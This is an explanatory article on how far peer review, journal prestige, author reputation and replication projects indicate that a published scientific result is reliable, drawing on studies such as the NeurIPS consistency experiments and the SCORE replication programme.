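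Journals use more than one reviewer, which helps. If each has a 30% chance of catching a given error and they work independently, two have a 51% chance of catching it and three have a 66% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Even at 66%, reviewers would usually miss at least one error in a paper with three major ones.

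Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training peer reviewers may help them detect slightly more errors, while emails reminding them to use a checklist probably do little or nothing. Results were better for the narrower task of checking whether reports of randomised trials contain the necessary information. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to do this with an online tool, and the trainees detected inadequate reporting more often than the journals' usual reviewers did.

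Published papers also contain errors that a reviewer could have caught with a calculator. A t-statistic and its degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can check whether the three numbers agree. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used the output of a program that had run this check on 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience. In 12.6% of them, at least one reported p-value was on the wrong side of the significance threshold. The mistakes mostly favoured the authors. Of the results that were not significant when recalculated, 4.8% were reported as significant, but only 0.3% of the significant ones were reported as not significant. The program misread some tests, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it is harder to explain the imbalance between the two kinds of error by misreading.

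### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers of the same paper do not usually give it similar marks, so they cannot both be measuring its quality accurately. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Correlation-type measures of agreement averaged 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.17. Malički and Mehmani cite figures from 2,416 Elsevier journals, where reviewers of the same manuscript made exactly the same first-round recommendation only 30% of the time.

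Some disagreement is useful. An editor may pick one reviewer for the statistics and another for the subject matter, and they should notice different things. But Aczel and colleagues reply that studies of agreement mostly concern reviewers rating papers on the same scale. When 23 journals asked reviewers nine specific questions, Malički and Mehmani found at least partial agreement on whether the structure and writing needed work for 72% of manuscripts, compared with 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described. These figures are discouraging for a reader who hopes that reviewers have vetted the result. Asking the questions may have helped a little. Exact agreement on the final recommendation was 41%, up from 31% earlier at the same journals, but the comparison was not randomised.

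It isn't clear what would make reviewers agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors they studied, which included reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, had small effects on agreement.

### Two committees for the same paper

The best evidence on how much decisions depend on who reviews a paper comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In that field, a paper at a selective conference counts for about as much as one in a good journal. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and had two separate committees judge each one. In 2021 the committees didn't know that a second copy existed.

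| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Other reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The same decisions give an overall disagreement rate of only 23% because both committees rejected most submissions.

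Many of the split decisions were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16% if the committees are counted as agreeing whenever one of them had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. The organisers also showed senior reviewers the other committee's reports and asked what had happened. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. However, in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

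NeurIPS would not have made more reliable choices by being more selective. The conference gives its most highly rated papers a talk or a "spotlight". If it had accepted only those papers, one committee would have chosen 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with three papers on both lists. That is 8% better than choosing at random, whereas the actual decisions were 35% better. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the choice of talks depends partly on what will interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality.

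In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, looked for the source of the disagreement. They split each reviewer's score into three parts: a judgement shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed general generosity, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual opinion.

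Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to citations (r = 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at telling which of the rest were best. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so this supports only a limited conclusion about correctness. The experiments have the same limitation, since a committee can reject a correct paper for being dull. Even perfect agreement between committees would not prove much because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong.

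### Preprints and their published versions

If peer review often corrected a paper's main result, the published version would often differ from the preprint. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 biomedical preprints with those of the published articles. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. More than half had small changes that adjusted, strengthened or softened a conclusion, and many of the rest had no meaningful change.

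These papers had an unusually quick passage. Only 3–4% of the preprints from the period had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, when the sample closed, and a manuscript that needed major repairs would probably have taken longer. Other studies give a range of results:

| Source | Papers compared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* | Clinical studies, preprint and journal article | Interpretation in 3.8%, main numerical results in 18.9% |
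| *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* | 139 studies of COVID-19 treatments with more than one version | Abstract's conclusion in 24%, important changes to results in 21% |
| *An evaluation of the preprints* | Preprints from the 2022 mpox emergency | Few changes affected the main conclusions, but three reversed them |

The high figure for COVID-19 treatments includes changes between preprint versions, which reviewers may not have requested. Some studies also added patients between versions. Even so, a reader in 2020 deciding whether a drug worked had more reason to wait for the final version than a reader of ordinary biology did.

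Reporting improves slightly between the preprint and the journal version. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (2020), Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues had three people check each paper against a list of details it should contain, such as the statistical test used and whether the experimenters knew which animals had received the treatment. Journal versions included 4.7 percentage points more of these details than the preprints of the same papers. The improvement was no larger in journals with a higher impact factor. The checkers could usually tell which version came from a journal, which may have influenced them a little.

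These comparisons cover only preprints that a journal eventually accepted, so they can show how much review changes a paper but not how well it filters out bad ones. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* therefore goes too far when it concludes from them that there is no evidence for trusting preprints less than journal articles. About a third of biology preprints had not appeared in a journal within two years, and these may have failed review or never gone through it. The mpox study compared unpublished preprints with published ones and found no pattern that distinguished them, but it covered a single emergency.

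Conclusions may change so little because the preprints were already sound, or because the reviewers missed their flaws. The trials with planted errors suggest that missed flaws are at least part of the reason.

### Prestigious journals

In psychology and neuroscience, a famous journal is a weaker sign of a reliable result than journalists and researchers often assume. Dougherty and Horne compared journals' impact factors with three measures of quality in those fields, and impact factor did well on only one. Errors that changed whether a result was significant fell from about four per 100 statistical tests in the lowest-impact journals to just under two in the highest. Nearly all of that improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2, so famous journals had only slightly fewer of these errors than ordinary ones.

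The second measure, the strength of the evidence behind each significant result, was slightly lower in high-impact journals. For a reader who starts at even odds, the probability that an effect was real fell on average from about 0.90 at the lowest impact factors to 0.87 at the highest. The p-values in high-impact journals also tended to be closer to the significance threshold.

For the third measure, they used 190 attempts to replicate published findings. Replications succeeded less often when the original had appeared in a higher-impact journal, but the data were only 1.5 times as likely if that relationship was real as if there was none, which is close to no evidence either way. The replicated studies were also not a random sample of psychology. Citations did not predict replication, and papers with at least one error that affected significance had slightly more citations on average (52)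 than papers without one (47).

Dougherty and Horne did not preregister these analyses, and the program that collected the statistics couldn't distinguish a paper's central claim from a minor one. The differences are also too small to be much use in judging any one article. But the study does rule out impact factor as a strong sign of reliability, at least in these fields.

This is probably because leading journals favor new and surprising results, which are less often true. By the earlier formula, with a power of 0.8, if a journal favors bolder hypotheses and one in ten is true instead of one in five, the share of its significant results that are true falls from 80% to 64%. Such a journal would have to require stronger evidence to be as reliable as other journals, but in this sample the leading journals' evidence was, if anything, weaker.

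### Reviewers and significant results

Reviewers also affect what readers see by preferring some results to others. In *Publication Biases in Replication Studies* (2021), Adam Berinsky, James Druckman and Teppei Yamamoto gave political science professors at American universities descriptions of invented studies that varied in whether the result was significant and whether the study was a replication. The professors favoured significant results. They also somewhat favoured original studies over replications, and replications that contradicted the original over those that confirmed it, but both of these preferences were much weaker than the preference for significance.

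People may judge a real manuscript differently from an invented study. Part of the bias against null results also comes from authors, who often don't submit them. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites evidence that reviewers, like other readers, prefer results that fit their own views.

Reviewers' preference for significant results does not by itself make a published significant result less likely to be true. If 1,000 teams each test a different hypothesis once, hiding all the null results leaves the same mixture of true and false positives. However, the preference also hides the null results of other teams that tested the same claim, and it makes published effects too large on average. It also gives teams a reason to keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and reviewers will not be able to see that they did this.

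### AI-written papers and reviews

The results of Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models have made polished writing a less reliable sign of good work, but the models can also help reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine-learning conference. A system of language models read more than 20,000 reviews and sent the reviewers private suggestions, for example where a comment was vague or seemed to misunderstand the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and more informative. This improvement doesn't show that the conference accepted fewer false results, which would need a test more like the ones with planted errors.

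Aczel and colleagues suggest that AI could take over tedious jobs such as checking analyses and code, though they think people would have to verify its output. This seems the more promising use for readers, because human reviewers rarely look for inconsistent p-values or code that doesn't produce the published numbers. An AI reviewer that sees only the manuscript still can't find an analysis that the authors left out.

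### The case for abolishing review before publication

Some researchers would abolish peer review before publication because it does so little measurable good. The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright make the most systematic case in their 2021 article *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* They propose that authors publish their papers online as soon as they think them ready, and that journals select and discuss work that is already public. After considering the likely effects on scientists' behavior, they conclude that abolition would be an improvement or make no difference wherever the evidence allows a judgment. Results would come out sooner, and researchers would save the time they now spend reviewing papers already rejected elsewhere.

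Their argument depends on how one treats effects that nobody has measured. *Peer Review*, an overview from 2012, reports that an earlier Cochrane review found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, but also found few randomised trials. Authors may take more care because they expect reviewers to read the paper, and they might take less if review disappeared. Comparing preprints with published versions would miss this effect, since most preprint authors expect review too.

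Aczel and colleagues add that reviewing teaches younger scientists how to evaluate research and helps a field agree on common standards. They also warn that many preprints attract no comments. Peer review gives every paper sent out for review at least a couple of careful readers, including papers by unknown authors on unfashionable topics. Without it, attention would probably go to work that is already prominent. People outside the field would lose the most, because they can't judge the methods themselves and would have one less way to tell a serious paper from a worthless one.

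Some reforms would keep peer review but change how it works. Reviewers could judge only whether a paper is technically sound and leave its importance to readers, as *PLOS ONE* already asks them to do. Journals could also publish reviewers' reports, so that readers could see whether anyone had questioned the statistics. Published reports are still uncommon. In the sample that Brierley and colleagues studied, they were available for 3.4% of the papers on COVID-19 and 12.4% of the others.

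### How much confidence the label should add

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful journal accepts 40% of the manuscripts whose main claim is true and 20% of those whose main claim is false. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 67%. But authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. If 90% of true claims and 75% of false ones end up in some peer-reviewed journal, publication in any such journal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability from 50% to 55%.

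The label means even less if the reader doesn't recognise the journal, because it may be a predatory journal, which charges authors a fee and does little or no reviewing. Aczel and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 such journals existed in 2014 and had published nearly half a million articles. If a journal has real reviewers, a reader can reasonably assume that the paper reports its methods somewhat more fully than a typical preprint and that a few specialists saw no fatal flaw in the text, but not that anyone checked the data.

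Readers can also easily count peer review twice. The share of published psychology findings that replicate already reflects the effect of peer review, because all of those findings passed it. A reader who uses that share as a starting estimate should not change it after learning that a particular psychology paper was peer-reviewed.

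## Does an author's track record predict whether a result holds up?

A researcher whose earlier work was good may be more likely to produce reliable results, because skill and care persist. Someone who recruited enough participants and checked the data in one study will probably do the same in the next. Well-known researchers also have more to lose if they publish something wrong, which gives them a reason to check their results first.

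Researchers usually become well known by publishing striking results, and selective reporting is an easy way to produce them. Suppose two equally able researchers each run ten small studies. One reports all ten, including seven that found no effect. The other tries several analyses of each study and publishes ten positive findings. The second researcher will probably have more citations and a better job, but less reliable results.

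Both arguments can be right because "track record" can mean different things. It can mean fame, which comes with citations, prizes and posts at well-known universities. It can mean careful methods, such as using large samples and correcting errors. It can also mean that other teams have repeated the researcher's earlier experiments and got the same results. The case for trusting reputation rests mainly on careful methods and successful replications, while the case against it concerns fame. Most of the evidence is about fame, because citations are easy to count.

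### What a failed result costs a researcher

Researchers tend to lose citations when their results fail to replicate, though often not many. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure was associated with an average fall of 14% in citations to the original paper over 14 years.

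When a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, the authors' earlier work tends to be cited less. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Retraction Penalty* that after a single retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers. They found no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

Survey answers also suggest that how a researcher responds to an error matters more than the error itself. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults about an imaginary Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. Participants rated X's ability and ethics and how likely the result was to be true, and rated all three again after learning what happened next.

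When another researcher replicated the result, ratings of X's ability rose by d = 0.27 and ratings of the result's truth by 0.57. When the replication failed, X's reputation fell if X criticised the replication, but rose above its starting level if X accepted that the original result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the results differed. X's ratings also rose if X published a failed attempt to replicate X's own result (0.26 for ability and 0.44 for ethics) and fell if X dismissed one (−0.34 and −0.29). Participants thought least of X for publishing the original result and moving on to other topics (−0.50 and −0.40).

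A sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though they were more forgiving of X for moving on. They also compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. Far more of them rated the scientist with certain results as the better and more ethical one. But they expected the scientist with exciting results to have a better chance of getting a job, keeping it and winning acclaim.

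Participants knew almost nothing about X beyond what was in the survey, and the researchers were not a representative sample. If the researchers are right about their profession, colleagues' respect depends largely on care, but careers depend more on exciting results. A reader outside the field can easily look up a professor's job and citations, but will find it much harder to learn how that professor responded to a failed replication.

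### A model's scores for 14,000 psychology papers

The largest study of authors' track records used a machine-learning model, because researchers have tried to replicate only a small share of papers. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained the model to link patterns of words to replication success, using the text of 388 papers that other teams had already tried to replicate. They then used it to score 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over 20 years.

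Papers scored higher if their authors had published more and been cited more over their careers. Neither the prestige of an author's university nor the number of citations to the paper itself was related to the score. Papers that received more media attention scored lower. In the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, Yang attributes this to surprising results being less likely to replicate and more likely to make the news. In Times Higher Education, the team called it "unwise" to judge a paper's merit by its media coverage.

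Scores also varied with the type of research. According to Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023), the average score was 0.50 for non-experimental papers and 0.39 for experiments. Among subfields, personality psychology scored highest (55%) and developmental psychology lowest (36%). Part of the link between authors' records and scores may therefore come from what they study. For example, if personality psychologists tend to publish more papers each, publishing more would be associated with higher scores even if they were no more careful than others.

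The main objection is that the scores are predictions, not replications. Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and her colleagues raised it in a letter to the journal, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of them expanded on it in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that 388 papers are far too few to train such a model, and that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields, where the patterns the model had learned might not hold. They also thought authors could easily raise their scores by changing how they write.

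A second letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023), identified 37 duplicate entries in the training data and three papers with conflicting labels, because one replication had succeeded and another had failed. Duplicates can make a model look more accurate than it is, because it may be tested on a paper it was trained on. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model, its accuracy was 63% instead of the reported 68%. It rose to 70% after they cleaned the data and adjusted the method, so the model's accuracy did not depend on the duplicates. However, the average score for developmental psychology rose notably, which casts doubt on the ranking of subfields.

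They also found that the scores correlated with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns, which need not be a fault. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, analysed 299 studies that other teams had tried to replicate. Wording improved their predictions of which studies would replicate, even after they accounted for the topic, the statistics and several facts about the authors. Studies that replicated tended to use detailed, confident language, while the others were vaguer and more positive. But if experienced authors write more confidently whether or not they are right, a model trained to associate confidence with replication will give them higher scores even when they are wrong.

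Wu and colleagues defended the scientific value of machine learning in their *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). According to AI Snake Oil, they did not engage with the substance of the criticism. It also says they had checked whether the model worked on unfamiliar papers by training it on one subfield and testing it on another. The critics consider this check too weak because all the training papers had seemed important enough for someone to replicate, and most came from prestigious journals.

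The finding about authors doesn't depend entirely on the model. Yang told the University of Notre Dame that, in the smaller set of papers researchers had actually tried to replicate, success also correlated with the first author's career citations, but not significantly with the prestige of the author's institution. This doesn't show that fame itself makes a result more reliable, since citations accumulate with experience and probably, to some extent, with competence.

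### What a record adds to the paper's own statistics

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained models on 131 replications using dozens of features, including facts about the authors. The best predictors were the original study's p-value, effect size and power. The full model was somewhat more accurate than one that used only the effect size and p-value, but this comparison doesn't show whether the facts about the authors helped, because the full model also used other features, such as the paper's length and the type of effect. The 2015 project that supplied most of these replications had found the experimenters' experience unimportant.

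Results can even be weaker when researchers have more experience. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers on events such as new laws and changes in trading rules. Many researchers had reused the same events to study different outcomes. Claims were less robust when their authors had written more papers on these events, with other features of the papers held fixed. This may be because researchers who keep returning to the same events test many outcomes, some of which will look significant by chance.

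Some psychologists have argued that replications fail because the people who attempt them are less skilled than the original researchers. If so, accomplished researchers should get larger effects when they repeat an experiment. Protzko and Schooler tested this in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (2020), using 100 replications of five psychology studies in which many teams had followed the same instructions. They measured accomplishment by the h-index, which is 10 for someone with ten papers that have at least ten citations each.

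The researchers' h-index ranged from 0 to 54 but had no overall relation to the effects the teams found. For one of the five studies, on whether self-control runs out with use, researchers with a higher h-index found smaller effects. This is a limited test of skill, because only one of the five original findings replicated when the teams' results were combined. If the other four effects don't exist, even the most skilful experimenter could not have found them. The teams also followed shared instructions, which left less room for skill than designing their own studies would have.

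### One manuscript under two names

Reviewers judge a paper considerably more favorably when its author is famous. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real finance manuscript by two of the study's researchers. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at the same university, so its prestige could not explain any difference in the reviews.

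A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison used 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received a manuscript that named only Inoua, only Smith, or neither.

| Recommendation | Inoua named | No name | Smith named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Major revision | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| Minor revision | 8% | 22% | 38% |
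| Accept | 2% | 2% | 21% |

The name also changed how reviewers judged the evidence. Only about a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with more than half of those who saw Smith's. All the reviewers saw the same data and conclusions, though a reader might reasonably trust a laureate more about work the manuscript doesn't describe, such as how carefully the team checked its data.

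The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, and few authors are as famous as Smith. The two names may also have suggested different ethnic backgrounds, so fame may not explain the whole gap. The disadvantage for unknown authors may be smaller in normal reviewing. Reviewers who learned Inoua's name from the invitation and still agreed to review the paper were more lenient. Their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name, though Smith's advantage remained large.

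Publication and reputation aren't independent cues, because reviewers respond to the author's name. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a famous author has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the chance to 60%. Suppose also that acceptance by a certain journal has a ratio of 2 when reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. Treating the two cues as independent would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

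But if reviewers go easy on famous authors, the journal might accept 80% of their true claims and 70% of their false ones. A true claim is then only 1.14 times as likely to be accepted as a false one, so acceptance raises the chance that the claim is true from 60% to 63%. Huber and colleagues did not measure how well reviewers separated true claims from false ones, so we don't know how much this leniency weakens acceptance as evidence. By the same reasoning, acceptance is stronger evidence when the author is little known or the journal hides authors' names from reviewers.

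Reputation also rests partly on earlier publications, and the author's name may have helped get those published too. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in 1968 as the "Matthew effect", in which eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. A long list of papers in good journals is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

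### Earlier results that others replicated

Successful replications are more direct evidence of reliability than citations, and even a few can be informative. Suppose that results from half the labs in a field replicate 80% of the time, and results from the other half replicate 40% of the time. If we know nothing about a lab, its next result has a 60% chance of replicating. If its last two results both replicated, it has an 80% chance of being one of the better labs, and the chance for its next result rises to 72%. If both failed, the chance for its next result falls to 44%.

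Real labs may differ less than this, and success with one kind of experiment may not carry over to another. None of the studies described here reports whether authors whose earlier results replicated are more likely to have their later results replicate. Most authors also have too few independently tested results for a reader to make the calculation. Methodological care is easier to check, because a reader can see whether an author's earlier papers had large samples and available data, and whether the author later corrected any mistakes.

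### Retractions

Retractions are the easiest part of a bad track record to look up. They are uncommon even among highly cited scientists, though less so at the very top. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, examined roughly the most-cited 2% of scientists in each field, excluding retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault. Of the 217,097 scientists ranked by career citations, 3.3% had at least one retraction, compared with 4.0% of those ranked by citations in 2023 alone. Among the top 1,000 scientists on each list, the figures were 13.8% and 11.1%.

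These figures show that some highly cited scientists publish work with serious errors, but not that famous scientists are less careful than others. Those with retractions had published far more papers (a median of 270, compared with 160 for the others on the career list), so they had more chances to make a mistake or to have a careless co-author. Other researchers probably also examine famous work more closely.

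A single retraction can also mean that an honest author found a mistake and reported it, but many retractions by the same author are harder to explain that way. Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, examined 1,330 retracted medical trials. Six of the 30 researchers with the most retractions in the world had co-authored 290 of the trials, or 22%. Eighteen highly cited scientists with at least ten retractions each had co-authored 25%, and the two sets of trials mostly overlapped.

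This concentration arises partly because investigators check the rest of an author's work after several retractions, while similar problems in other authors' work may go unnoticed. Even so, several retractions for fabricated data are a good reason to distrust an author's remaining papers, since the same person may have supplied the data for those too.

The absence of retractions is much less informative. About 96% of highly cited scientists have none, so a clean record barely distinguishes one from another. Retractions can also come late. Journals retracted the six authors' trials a median of 14 years after publication, compared with 16 months for the other trials. Five of the six were among the most-cited scientists in their fields. Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese researcher and one of the six, had his first retractions almost ten years after other scientists raised concerns in letters to journals.

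Many doubtful papers are never retracted. Lyu and colleagues cite a check of 95 trials included in Cochrane reviews. The check raised some concerns about 24 trials and serious concerns about another six, but journals had retracted or published a warning about only two of those 30.

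## How often do published results replicate?

Testing a claim again with new data is a more direct check than looking at the journal, citations or author's record. Since 2015, several large projects have done this for many published claims. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the tested claims replicate by the most common definition, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The new effects are usually half the original size or less. Replication rates in laboratory biology have been lower.

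### The first large projects

In the best-known early project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials when it could get them. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications produced one. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original studies. Replications produced a significant result for about 50% of the studies in cognitive psychology and about 25% of those in social psychology.

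The economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues then ran two projects with larger samples. In 2016 they reported replications of 18 laboratory experiments in economics, of which 11 (61%) succeeded, with effects about two-thirds as large as the originals. In 2018 they reported on 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen (62%) succeeded, and the average effect was half the original size.

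Each of these projects covered a few journals and mostly tested experiments that were fairly easy to repeat. They therefore provided little evidence of how often findings replicate in fields such as sociology or education, where researchers often analyse surveys and official records instead of running experiments.

### The test of 274 claims

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of research. It was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which also tested whether people and software could predict the replication outcomes. The researchers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. They took one claim from most of these 1,500 papers and several from 200. Each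 claim had to concern people or groups of people and rest on a positive statistical result, usually a p-value below 0.05.

The selection stopped being random at that point, because research teams could take on only the claims for which they had the skills, time and money. They started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Each team preregistered its plan after independent reviewers and, if willing, one of the original authors had checked it. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original researchers had not used.

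Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 98 gave no significant result, and 24 gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Some papers had many more claims than others, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated a rate that counted each paper equally. If one of a paper's three claims replicated, the paper counted as a third of a success. By this count, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 49.3% figure is more useful to someone reading a single paper, because a few papers with many claims can't have a large effect on it.

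The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that is associated with the other, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%. The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original for 80% of papers.

The drop was steeper when teams collected new data (from 0.28 to 0.11) than when they used existing data (from 0.13 to 0.10). Yet the success rates were similar, at 48% of papers with new data and 51% with existing data. This may be because some of the replications with existing data had less statistical power, so they could miss an effect even when it had hardly shrunk.

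### Differences between fields

The six fields had similar results:

| Field | Papers | Significant in the same direction | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
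| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Differences this large would often arise by chance if all six fields had the same true rate (p = 0.76). But most of the groups are too small to show that the rates are equal. Education, for example, had only 13 papers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 83%.

The ranking of fields also depends on whether one counts papers or claims. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the 225 claims whose effects could be expressed as correlations. Counting claims instead of papers moved economics from last place to third, with 63% of its replications significant, compared with 53% in psychology and 41% in sociology. Economics also had the largest average correlation in the replications, at 0.24.

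*A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects, mostly in psychology and the social sciences. It found no robust link between replication rates and either field or journal impact, and no overall improvement over time. A reader therefore has little reason to trust a paper more because it comes from political science rather than psychology. The gap in replication rates between cognitive and social psychology in the 2015 project suggests that the type of study may matter more than the discipline.

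### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication to their results. Depending on the definition, between 28.6% and 74.8% of papers replicated.

Whether a result counts as replicated can depend on the definition used. Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people found 0.10. These are the median sample sizes and correlations in the project, so the pair is fairly typical.

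One definition of a successful replication requires a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. A correlation of 0.10 among 545 people has a p-value of about 0.02, so the replication succeeds by this definition.

Another definition requires the original effect to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the replication's data. Here that range is 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so the same replication fails.

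This comparison treats 0.25 as exact, although the original study had sampling error too. A prediction interval allows for the error in both studies and gives the range where the result of a replication this size should usually fall if both studies measured the same true effect. Here the range is 0.09 to 0.39, and the replication's 0.10 is just inside it, so the replication again succeeds by this criterion.

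To calculate these intervals, statisticians convert each correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for a sample of N people. The two correlations become 0.255 and 0.100, with standard errors of 0.070 and 0.043. The standard error for the prediction interval is √(0.070² + 0.043²) = 0.082. The interval is therefore 0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.082, or 0.094 to 0.416, which converts back to correlations of 0.09 to 0.39.

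The table adds three more definitions and gives the share of papers that met each one:

| The replication succeeds if | Invented pair | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled together give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| Its effect isn't significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69.3% |
| Its effect lies inside the prediction interval | Success | 51.2% |
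| It is significant in the same direction | Success | 49.3% |
| Its effect lies inside the original's confidence interval | Failure | 38.6% |
| The original effect lies inside its confidence interval | Failure | 28.6% |

Pooling gives the highest rate because it includes the original result, which was almost always significant. The confidence-interval definitions are much stricter, and they also count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original.

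Every definition of a successful replication gives odd results in some cases. If the test is statistical significance, a correlation of only 0.02 would count as a successful replication of 0.25 in a study of 10,000 people, because at that sample size 0.02 is significant. The prediction interval test can be too easy to pass when studies are small. If an original study of 30 people found a correlation of 0.40 and a replication with 100 people found 0.05, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.69, so the replication would count as a success despite finding almost no correlation.

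The success rate in the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project also depended on how success was defined. It was 36% when success meant a statistically significant replication, 47% when it meant that the original effect lay inside the replication's confidence interval, and 68% when it meant a significant result after pooling the original study with its replication.

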